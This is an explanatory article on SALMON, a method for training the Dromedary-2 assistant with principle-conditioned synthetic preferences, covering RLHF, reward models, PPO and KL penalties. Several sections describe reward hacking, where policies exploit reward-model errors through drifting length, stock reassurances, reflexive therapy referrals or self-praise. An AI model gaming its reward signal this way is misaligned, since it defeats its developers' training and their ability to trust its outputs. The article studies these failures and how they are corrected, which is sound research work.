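# SALMON and Dromedary-2: reinforcement learning from synthetic, principle-based preferences

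## Preference training and what SALMON set out to replace

SALMON is a method for training a language model to be a chat assistant, using written principles instead of newly collected human judgements. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and Dromedary-2, an assistant built with it from Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The group worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The method mostly follows reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train such assistants, but differs in where the feedback comes from and what input the scoring model receives.

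### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a base model with a further-trained one on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with stray web text about an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included RLHF, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

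OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three-step method that became standard: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times its size.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to answer prompts by training to reproduce those responses token by token. But each demonstration shows the model only one response, without indicating which others would have been better or worse. Demonstrations are also slow and expensive to write. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its assistant, describes a check of 180 examples in which the fine-tuned model's outputs were often as good as those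 written by annotators. Meta concluded that its annotators' time was better spent comparing responses than writing them.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

To make a comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, usually both sampled from the model being trained, and picks the better response. The reward model learns from many such choices. It is typically a language model whose last layer outputs one number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, instead of next-token probabilities.

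Nobody tells the reward model what the number should be. The link between scores and choices is an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

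Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of about 73%, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If training widens the gap to 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the model had instead scored A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, the probability would have been only 27% and the loss 1.31, and the correction to the model's weights would have been much larger. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to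 the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Reward models predict human preferences better when the responses differ more in quality. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the *Llama 2* helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one response significantly better. Where they were unsure or saw a negligible difference, it agreed on 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A reward model is therefore usable for judging large differences in quality but poor at judging small ones, and reinforcement learning will optimize for both kinds of judgment.

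### Reinforcement learning against the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Dromedary-2 was trained with the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

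Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With $\pi_\phi$ for the policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INIT}}$ for a frozen copy of the model it started from, training seeks to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{INIT}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Sun and colleagues write the same expression with a minus sign in front, as a loss to minimize. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is computed by dividing the probability of each response the policy generates by that response's probability under the frozen copy, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over responses. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3, which the coefficient $\beta$ converts into a penalty in points of reward.

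The policy that exactly maximizes the objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring responses.

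In practice the penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 with divergences typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point of reward. They suspected it might be unnecessary.

### Why a fixed reward model gets hacked

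The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. If some feature of a response raises the score without making the response better, the policy will drift towards that feature, which is called reward hacking. This requires no intent and can happen whenever the reward model has an error and the policy is trained long enough to exploit it.

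Measuring the effect with people is expensive, because one needs fresh human judgements at many points during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this with a simulation. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human annotators, had it label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the small models and watched the large one's score. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score rose, reached a peak and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true score under reinforcement learning fitted

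$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ reflects how fast optimization pays at first and $b$ how fast the errors catch up. The peak comes at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More comparisons helped as well, though below about 2,000 of them the reward models did barely better than chance.

The same experiments give reason to doubt that the KL penalty solves the problem. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early: the policy moved less far along the same curve, and its true score at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their setup also leaves out the difference between what annotators choose and what people actually want, so real training could go wrong in ways the curve does not capture.

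Response length is the standard example of how the error arises. Longer responses in the preference data may really be better, so the reward model learns to favor length. The policy then writes longer and longer responses, well beyond the range where the correlation held. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in their other experiments. At Anthropic, early policies began recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

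Length is one example of a more general problem, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze as distribution shift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model is trained on responses from the starting policy, but after a few updates the policy writes different responses, and the reward model has to score kinds of text that were rare or absent in its training data. Their argument implies that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not be enough. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses will generally fit later responses badly. Their remedy gives more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. It needs no new labels, and it beat ordinary PPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

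More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain, so there is good reason to move a policy further from its starting point only when there is more preference data. They tested the dependence on $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found a close fit. Over that 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%. Their labels came from a model, and they selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, so the law remains untested on a full RLHF run.

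### Fresh preferences, week after week

Anthropic and Meta both dealt with the shift by collecting new human preferences. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy, roughly every week. They reasoned that the reward model was least reliable at high scores because its training data contained few high-scoring responses, and that a policy trained to score highly was a good source of them.

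They had two pieces of evidence that the old reward model was at fault. In one test, they split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model while also scoring it with the second. The scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second. Some of the apparent progress was therefore specific to one reward model's mistakes. They acknowledge that this test would miss mistakes common to both models. In the other test, they held the number of comparisons constant at about 44,000 and varied only their origin. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on newer policies' responses. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from using more recent data.

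Meta did much the same on a larger scale. *Llama 2* describes weekly batches of human preferences and five successive versions of the assistant. Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each round of tuning because, according to the paper, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly once the policy's responses change.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the gain from such rounds. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra $b\,d\log k$ of true reward, or about $1.6\,b\,d$ for five rounds. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which they did not check. Even so, it explains why laboratories paid for the labels and why the arrangement is awkward for anyone without a standing workforce of annotators, because preferences collected for the current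 policy lose value as soon as the policy improves.

### Written principles before SALMON

Anthropic had already replaced some of the annotators with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an assistant first criticizes and revises its own responses to harmful prompts using written principles, and a base model is trained on the revisions. The resulting model then writes pairs of responses to further prompts. A second language model receives each pair with one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and its probabilities for answering "A" or "B" become the preference label. These synthetic labels cover only harmlessness, and people still supplied the helpfulness labels. An ordinary reward model is trained on the mixture. As in RLHF, it takes a conversation and returns a number, and it never receives the principles as input. The policy could still hack this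 reward model. Overtrained models answered hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and Bai and colleagues responded in part by rewording the principles. Because the principles are used only for labeling, a new wording can affect the policy only after the responses are relabeled and another reward model is trained.

SALMON also builds on Self-Align, an earlier method from largely the same group, which uses principles to produce supervised training data and has no reward model. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, had a base model write prompts and then answer them with 16 principles and five worked examples in its context. They fine-tuned the base model on its own answers, with the principles and examples removed, and added a final stage to make its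 replies more detailed. Applying this method to LLaMA-65b produced the first Dromedary from fewer than 300 lines of human-written material. Dromedary-2 starts from a policy trained with an improved version of Self-Align.

### The question the paper asks

Before SALMON, researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the general name for training on synthetic preferences, to make models safer after human feedback had made them helpful. Constitutional AI needed a helpful RLHF model to write the first responses and the revisions. Sun and colleagues ask whether AI feedback can fully replace human feedback in training a base model for general ability as well as safety. They say their paper gives "definitive confirmation" that it can.

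SALMON makes two claims. The first is that synthetic preferences can teach helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so no RLHF-trained model has to come first. The second is that researchers don't need to collect new comparisons every week. SALMON's reward model takes principles as input along with the response, so when the policy finds a hack, researchers can write a principle against it and keep the same reward model. The second claim is more novel, because Constitutional AI could correct a reward model only by retraining it. Calling the data "fully" synthetic is too strong, because the reward model was first trained on existing preference datasets, one of which consisted of Anthropic's human comparisons.

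## A reward model that scores responses by written principles

An ordinary reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$ from a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. SALMON's reward model computes $r(x, y, P)$, where $P$ is a short list of principles in ordinary language, so one response can score high under some principles and low under others. But if the same response were preferred under nearly every list in the training data, the model could fit the data well by scoring general quality alone. Sun and colleagues therefore needed a dataset in which changing the principles often changes which response is preferred, and most of the steps they used to build it serve that purpose.

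### Judging each pair under ten principles

The prompts come from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Sun and colleagues took the first prompt of each conversation, about 9,800 prompts, and sampled two responses to each from the initial policy, which is LLaMA-2-70b after supervised fine-tuning on Self-Align data. The same model then chose between the two responses under one principle at a time, as in Constitutional AI.

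The judge's preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, and it writes no explanation. A difference near zero means almost no preference, while a difference of 3 means one letter is about 20 times as likely as the other.

Language models also tend to favor an option because of its position, whatever the option contains. To correct for this, the judge compares each pair in both orders. Write $\ell_p(u, v)$ for the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B" when response $u$ appears as A, response $v$ appears as B, and $p$ is the principle. The preference for $y_0$ over $y_1$ is then

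$$s_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell_p(y_0, y_1) - \ell_p(y_1, y_0)\big].$$

Suppose the judge favors option A, which is listed first, by 1.5 when A is $y_0$ and by 0.5 when A is $y_1$. If the judge were asked only once, the preferred response would depend on the order. Averaging over both orders cancels the constant bias of 1 towards the first option and leaves a preference of 0.5 for $y_0$. It would not cancel a bias that varies with the content of the responses.

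Ten principles in two orders for 9,800 pairs come to about 196,000 judgements. Each takes one pass through the model and produces no new text, so the labeling is cheap by the standards of human annotation. These are the principles, in shortened form:

| Principle | What a good response does |
|---|---|
| Concise | Does the task or answers the question briefly and clearly |
| Honest and Accurate | Gives reliable facts and admits the limits of its knowledge |
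| Ethical | Contains nothing offensive or harmful and endorses no risky activity |
| Natural and Fluent | Reads smoothly, without repetition or awkward phrasing |
| Specific | Addresses the particular subject of the prompt |
| Educational and Engaging | Informs with accurate, current material and holds the user's interest |
| Methodical | Explains step by step before reaching a conclusion |
| Multilingual | Uses the user's language |
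| Creative | Offers original stories, poems, code and similar content |
| Comprehensive | Gives extensive relevant detail and several sides of a contentious topic |

Of the ten principles, only Ethical is mainly about harm. The other nine describe usefulness, honesty or style, so Sun and colleagues can start from a policy that has had no RLHF.

The ten principles do not describe a single ideal response. Concise and Comprehensive conflict on any question that has both a short answer and a long one. Multilingual makes no difference when both responses are in the user's language, and Creative matters little for a question whose answer is a date. Honest and Accurate is probably the hardest to apply, because the judge is the model that wrote both responses and can check them only against what it learned in training.

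### From ten scores to one label

To build a training example, Sun and colleagues draw a random subset of the ten principles, replace some with negative versions, and attach the list to the prompt and its two responses. They do not report how many principles they draw or how often they negate one. If they drew three per example, there would be 120 possible subsets, and 960 possible lists when each principle can be positive or negative, so a modest number of response pairs can yield very varied training data.

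The principle with the largest gap between the two responses decides the label. Let $n_p$ be $1$ for a principle in its positive form and $-1$ for a negated one. Then

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} |s_p|, \qquad y_0 \text{ wins if } n_{p^*}\, s_{p^*} > 0.$$

The paper's example has three principles, with Ethical negated. In the example, each response has a separate score, although the judging procedure yields only the difference between the two. This doesn't affect the label, which depends only on the differences.

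| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead | A's lead after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

A's lead of 2 on the negated Ethical principle is the largest gap, so A becomes the preferred response. The reward model then learns to score A above B when its input contains Concise, Specific and the negative of Ethical. If Ethical had appeared in its positive form, B would have won by the same 2 points, even though A was more concise and more specific. The same two responses can therefore appear in the training data with opposite labels when only the wording of one principle changes.

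Such reversals train the reward model to use the principles. Suppose Ethical always has the largest gap for some pair, and half of that pair's examples negate it. A reward model that ignores the principles must give A the same lead in every example. Its average loss is lowest when it scores the responses equally, and that loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A model that uses the principle can bring the loss close to zero. Sun and colleagues justify the negations differently, saying that they make the set of principles more diverse and help the reward model interpret prohibitions, which the method later needs to stop reward hacks.

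### What the reward model receives

The reward model is LLaMA-2-70b with a linear layer that turns its representation of the last token into the score. Before training on principles, it learned from about 320,000 existing preferences, half of them human comparisons that Anthropic collected.

The reward model's input starts with a description of a reviewer who judges the quality of an AI system's responses. It then includes the response, the user's prompt and an annotation guideline that lists the principles and ends by stating that a good response should meet all of the criteria. The input ends with the unfinished sentence "The quality of the output is", and the model produces a score in place of the next word.

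Because LLaMA-2 processes text from left to right, its representation of the response cannot depend on the principles, which come later. The model can relate the two only when it processes the guideline and the closing sentence.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss as before, with the list of principles added to both scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, P) - r(x, y_l, P)\big)\big].$$

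The reward model scores both responses in a comparison against the same list of principles. The loss therefore never compares a score under Concise with a score under Ethical, so scores are comparable only when both the prompt and the principles match.

Every synthetic pair comes from the initial policy, so SALMON's reward model is as exposed to distribution shift as an ordinary one. New principles can correct its scores afterwards, but they do not broaden the original training data.

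### When one principle decides for all

Using the largest gap to pick the preferred response filters out principles that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, the judge should have almost no preference under Multilingual when both responses are in the right language. This method also favors the judge's most confident preference. Meta's reward models did little better than chance on pairs that annotators found hard to separate, and a supervised model acting as judge is unlikely to do better. Adding up all the gaps would sometimes let several near-guesses outweigh one clear difference.

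But the reward model's guideline defines a good response as one that meets all of the criteria, and the label does not measure that. Suppose A's leads over B are +3 for Concise, −2 for Honest and Accurate, and −2 for Specific. A wins because +3 is the largest lead, even though A is worse on two of the three principles and one point behind in total. The paper's own example has a milder version of this problem. With Ethical in its positive form, the leads are +1, −2 and +1, which add up to a tie, but the rule would record a win for B.

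The rule comes close to "meets all criteria" when the large gap comes from an outright failure, such as a reply in the wrong language or one that encourages something dangerous, because the response that fails then loses, as it should. But the gap can be just as large when one response is excellent by some criterion and the other is merely adequate, and then there is no good reason for that criterion to override all the others.

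The label also discards the size of the gap. A lead of 0.2 and a lead of 6 both count as a win, and the paper describes no minimum lead for keeping a pair. It also describes no step that puts the ten principles on a common scale, which could matter a good deal. Length is easier to judge than accuracy, so the judge may give one response a large lead on Concise but only a small lead on Honest and Accurate, for example when two biographies give different dates. Concise would then often decide the label when the two principles are drawn together.

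Taking the largest of several uncertain numbers also tends to pick out errors. If the judge is badly wrong under one principle, that mistake may well produce the largest gap, and this becomes more likely as an example contains more principles. *RMBoost*, a later paper on generating preference data, cites noise as a reason why model-generated labels can impede reward model training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes struggles to tell which response is more helpful, and they compensate with extra rewards during reinforcement learning.

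One way to avoid the problem is to base each label on a single stated principle. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains on lists of responses ranked by one given principle, and *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025), a released reward model, scores a response against one principle that the user supplies. To apply several principles with a model that scores one at a time, the user has to decide explicitly how to weight the scores. SALMON's reward model does this weighting internally, and it learned how from labels that reflect only the largest gap.

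### Negations that do not say the opposite

The negative principles also have problems. The paper's negative version of Concise describes a response that avoids the task or fails to answer the question, rather than a long-winded one. A rambling response that eventually answers the question therefore satisfies neither version.

In the worked example, the judge does not compare the responses under the negative text. The score for a negated principle is the positive score with its sign reversed, so the odd wording affects what the reward model learns. Suppose two responses both answer the question, one in 40 words and one in 300. The judge prefers the short one under Concise. When Concise is negated, the long one wins, and the reward model learns that the 300-word answer is better at "not answering" than the 40-word one. This label is right for the opposite of Concise but has no connection with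 the sentence in the input.

The Ethical principle has a different fault. Its negative version, as printed in the worked example, is an instruction to "avoid" responses that are "free from" offense, discrimination or harm. The literal meaning of this double negative is that the AI should produce harmful content, and the label matches that meaning, but on a quick reading it can look like an instruction to avoid harmful material, which is close to the original principle. A reward model that relied on the words "avoid" and "harmful" without parsing the grammar would get the label backwards. The negative version also omits the original's clause about taking part in risky activities, so it reverses only half of the principle.

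These are the only two negations the paper prints, so the other eight may be better. Still, both bear on the claim that negative principles teach the reward model to follow prohibitions. When researchers later write principles against reward hacks, they state that the AI should avoid some behavior. But in the negated Ethical principle, the word "avoid" is paired with a label that favors the more harmful response. A large model may well parse the double negative correctly and learn something useful from it. It could also learn only that this one sentence reverses the usual preference, and nothing general about prohibitions.

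### Accuracy on Anthropic's test sets

Sun and colleagues tested the finished reward model on two Anthropic datasets of response pairs, one that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the response the crowdworker preferred. The figures for Meta's two models come from the LLaMA-2 paper.

| Scorer | Helpful | Harmless |
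|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 helpfulness reward model | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-2 safety reward model | 55.4 | 74.7 |
| SALMON reward model before principle training | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| SALMON reward model with helpful principles | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| SALMON reward model with safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 |
| SALMON reward model with added principles against self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Supervised model, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 |
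| Supervised model, asked which response is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 |

The principles clearly affect the scores. With the same weights, changing from helpful to safety principles lowers accuracy on the Helpful set by 12.9 points and raises it on the Harmless set by 7.1. Meta's two reward models, which it had to train separately on different mixtures of data, differ in the same direction, by 16.6 and 3.7 points. Changing a few sentences in one model's input therefore reproduces much of the difference between two models. A model scoring for safety should sometimes disagree with people who were judging helpfulness, so the lower accuracy on the Helpful set is not in itself a defect.

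These results could also mean that a suitable list of principles has little effect on the pre-trained model's scoring, while an unsuitable one merely disrupts it. With the fitting principles, accuracy is about the same as it was before principle training (72.1 compared with 71.8 on the Helpful set, and 71.2 compared with 70.3 on the Harmless set). With the other principles, it is well below. Accuracy on these two sets cannot rule out this explanation. The self-praise test is better evidence that the reward model follows the principles, because the right principle raises accuracy far above that of the pre-trained model.

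The gains of 0.3 and 0.9 points are too small to interpret, since an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about one point even with 2,000 test pairs. No single list of principles produced both gains. Averaged over the two test sets, the reward model's accuracy was 71.1% before principle training, 68.1% with helpful principles and 65.2% with safety principles. Principle training made the scores adjustable, but under each of the tested lists it made them somewhat worse overall at predicting what Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred.

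Sun and colleagues describe their reward models as competitive with Meta's, which learned from in-house human preferences. The best scores on the Helpful set are almost identical, and Meta's safety model is 3.5 points ahead on the Harmless set. But both sets come from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's human comparisons made up half of the preferences on which SALMON's reward model first trained. Meta's models had also seen Anthropic data, but mixed with a large collection from Meta's own annotators. The test therefore favors a model fitted mostly to public data. It shows that SALMON's reward model can predict the choices of a group of annotators after learning from their earlier choices, but it is little evidence of how the two would compare on new preferences from other people.

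The last two rows of the table help show where the accuracy comes from. They test the supervised model, which also judged the synthetic pairs, by asking it directly which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless. It agrees with the crowdworkers on a respectable 68.4% of the Helpful set but only 54.3% of the Harmless set, which is close to chance. Yet the reward model with safety principles reaches 71.2% on the Harmless set. Most of that accuracy could hardly have come from the supervised model's labels, because that model judges harmlessness poorly and the reward model already scored 70.3% before it was trained on them.

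The comparison is not exact, because the judge was given a plain question here but more detailed principles during labeling, which may have improved its judgments. Still, the simplest reading of the table is that the reward model learned to recognize helpful and harmless responses from existing preferences, many of them human, and learned from the synthetic preferences to change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on request.

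Two further experiments would have tested this reading. The first is to train a reward model on the synthetic preferences alone, without the 320,000 existing ones, which would show how much a model can learn about helpfulness from its own judgements. Sun and colleagues report no such model. The second is to test principles individually, for example to see whether Concise favors shorter responses and whether its negative version favors longer or more evasive ones. Each test above uses a small group of principles that all promote helpfulness or all promote safety, so it would not reveal whether the reward model had learned little more than the difference between those two goals. Sun had posted the reward model's weights online by mid-October 2023, so anyone able to run a 70-billion-parameter model could do the second experiment.

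## The reinforcement learning run that produced Dromedary-2

Sun and colleagues froze the finished reward model and trained the policy against it. The policy starts as the same Self-Align-trained LLaMA-2-70b that wrote and judged the synthetic response pairs. Their version of Self-Align adds a sixth worked example, with an answer that opens with an overview, goes into specifics and closes with a summary. With this example, they found they could leave out the original method's final stage, which had been used to make replies more detailed.

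### One prompt through the run

Suppose the next prompt is "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" The policy receives the prompt alone and writes a response of, say, 300 tokens. The training program then draws three principles at random from a list of 14, perhaps Vivid, Candor and Comprehensive, and puts them in the reward model's annotation guideline. The guideline also carries any added principles against reward hacks. The reward model returns one number, two hand-coded rules add a bonus for language and a bonus for length, and the KL penalty comes off the total:

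$$R = r(x, y, P) + m\,\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{lang}(y) = \mathrm{lang}(x)\big] + c\,\frac{|y|}{1024} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{INIT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $m$ is the language bonus, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $c$ is the length coefficient and $\beta$ is 0.02. If the reward model's score for a response to this ordinary question is 0.8 and the length bonus is 1.46, they add up to 2.26. If the response has become about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting policy, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.2. The total is then 2.06, leaving out the language bonus, whose size the paper does not give.

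Whether 2.06 is a good result depends on the prompt. PPO therefore uses a value model, which predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. Sun and colleagues start it as a copy of the reward model. If the value model predicted 1.5, the response beat the prediction by 0.56, a difference called the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, but moving a token's probability past a set limit in one update does not improve PPO's objective. The run applies no discount for distance, so the first word of a response gets as much credit for the final score as the last. It also rescales the advantages across each batch, so an update depends on how responses compare with one another, not on the absolute size of the rewards.

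### Fourteen principles, three at a time

The list for reinforcement learning is not the list of ten that Sun and colleagues used to train the reward model. Five principles carry over word for word: Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Educational and Engaging, Creative, and Multilingual. The other nine are as follows, in shortened form:

| Principle | What a good response does | Relation to the earlier ten |
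|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Gives extensive detail and several perspectives | Now limits the demand for detail to information-seeking tasks |
| Natural Language | Uses varied, natural wording without repetition | Close to Natural and Fluent |
| Consistent Reasoning | Is clear and logically sound, with no self-contradiction | New |
| Numerical Sensitive | Respects the numbers in the prompt and calculates correctly | New |
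| Analytical Structure | For analysis, opens with a summary and then gives many key points | New |
| Vivid | Uses lively, energetic language | New |
| Privacy Protection | Gives no personal identifying information or external web addresses | New |
| Candor | Avoids false information and explains what is wrong with a senseless question | New |
| Stand-Alone | Works as text only, without links, images or video | New |

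Half of the principles on the list are new to the reward model, which must generalize from others to apply them. Concise, Specific and Methodical are no longer on the list. Removing Concise matters most, because it was the only principle that favored brevity, while Comprehensive and Analytical Structure both favor more material.

Fourteen principles give 364 possible sets of three. The stated purpose of drawing a set at random for each prompt is to make the reward model's preferences more diverse. Random draws also limit how often any one principle can decide the score. The reward model learned from labels that followed whichever principle had the largest gap, so if all 14 were always present, a principle with typically large gaps could decide nearly every score. With random draws, each principle is present for only three prompts in 14, about 21%. The policy never receives the drawn principles,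 so it has to learn responses that score well on average across draws.

The draws also add noise. Scores under different principles are not comparable, so the same answer might score 2 under one set and 0.5 under another. Since the draw does not depend on the response, this noise cannot consistently favor one kind of answer, but it makes each score less reliable. The value model could remove much of the noise if its input included the principles, but Sun and colleagues do not say whether it did.

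Sun and colleagues deliberately draw principles unevenly for two kinds of prompt. They draw Ethical more often for red-teaming prompts, which are written to provoke harmful responses. If all principles were equally likely, Ethical would be missing for 79% of these prompts, and the reward model might score instructions for a weapon on whether they are vivid, creative and comprehensive. Similarly, the researchers draw Consistent Reasoning more often for reasoning prompts, because a mathematical solution can be lively and in the right language but still contradict itself.

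The SALMON paper does not report how much more often either principle was drawn. It mentions no higher rate for Numerical Sensitive, though that principle would seem as relevant to arithmetic as Consistent Reasoning. It is also unclear where the red-teaming prompts came from, since none of the named sources is a red-teaming collection. The paper suggests that a lack of specially designed red-teaming data may be one reason for the disappointing harmlessness results in a side experiment.

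### The prompts

Reinforcement learning reuses the 150,000 prompts of the supervised stage and adds 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 90,000 | Opening messages from conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared |
| OpenOrca (a sample) | 40,000 | Tasks from T0 and FLAN, which recast existing language datasets as instructions |
| Dolly | 10,000 | Prompts by employees of the software company Databricks |
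| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | Opening messages by volunteers |
| MATH | 7,500 | Competition mathematics problems |

The prompt collection includes only the first user message of each conversation, so the policy did not train on follow-up questions. ShareGPT supplies 57% of the prompts, so most of them are messages that people typed into ChatGPT in its first months.

The synthetic preferences came only from OpenAssistant prompts, but about 94% of the reinforcement learning prompts came from other sources. For most of the run, the reward model therefore applied its principles to kinds of requests that its principle training didn't cover. Its earlier training on 320,000 existing preferences may have helped, though that data had no principles attached.

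Sun and colleagues added the MATH problems to improve the model's mathematical ability. MATH includes worked solutions, but the run used only the problems, so the reward model scored responses without a reference answer. A tidy derivation of a wrong answer could therefore score well. The problems make up just under 5% of the prompts, or about 27 in an average batch of 576.

### Training a 70-billion-parameter model with small corrections

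PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the frozen starting policy, the reward model and the value model. At the usual two bytes per weight, one 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, more than one graphics processor of the time could hold. Sun and colleagues used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to about four bits each, leaves them fixed, and trains a small correction called an adapter. Even compressed, four separate copies would take about 140 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues report fitting all four models into one processor, so the models presumably share one compressed copy and differ in their adapters.

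The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices. The length of their shorter side, here 64, is the rank of the correction. A square matrix in LLaMA-2-70b has 8,192 rows and columns, or 67 million entries, while the two narrow matrices that correct it have about one million in total. Sun posted the finished adapter on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *dromedary-2-70b-qlora-delta-v1*, under the account zhiqings. It takes up 1.66 gigabytes, which at two bytes per number is about 830 million trained values, or 1.2% of the size of the full model.

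The KL coefficient stayed at 0.02 throughout the run. Swift, a toolkit for training language models, defaults to 0.05, and Anthropic used 0.001 in its 2022 work. These values are only roughly comparable because a coefficient's effect depends on how widely the rewards vary.

### The best results came early

Each PPO step used a batch of 576 responses, split into two rounds of gradient updates with 288 each. The learning rate peaked at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and then declined along a cosine curve. Sun and colleagues trained for two full passes over the data but usually found the best results at around 100 to 200 steps.

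If the data were all 157,500 prompts, two passes at 576 per step would take about 547 steps, so the best results came within the first 40% of training. By step 200 the policy would have written at most about 115,000 responses, less than one pass. Most prompts would have had either no response or one, scored under a single set of principles, so the averaging over principles happens across different prompts rather than over repeated attempts at the same one. The size of the dataset is somewhat uncertain, because the appendix refers to "held-out RL data" while the main text describes the same prompts as in the supervised stage.

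Reward hacking would be expected to produce an early peak, which matches the curve that Gao and colleagues found in their simulations. The decline in the learning rate is a less likely explanation. With 547 steps and an ordinary cosine schedule, the learning rate would still be at 70% of its peak by step 200, so the policy was still changing quickly when it stopped improving. The policy may also have learned what it could from the reward model by then, and later checkpoints may have been merely no better. A plot of reward and quality against training steps would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

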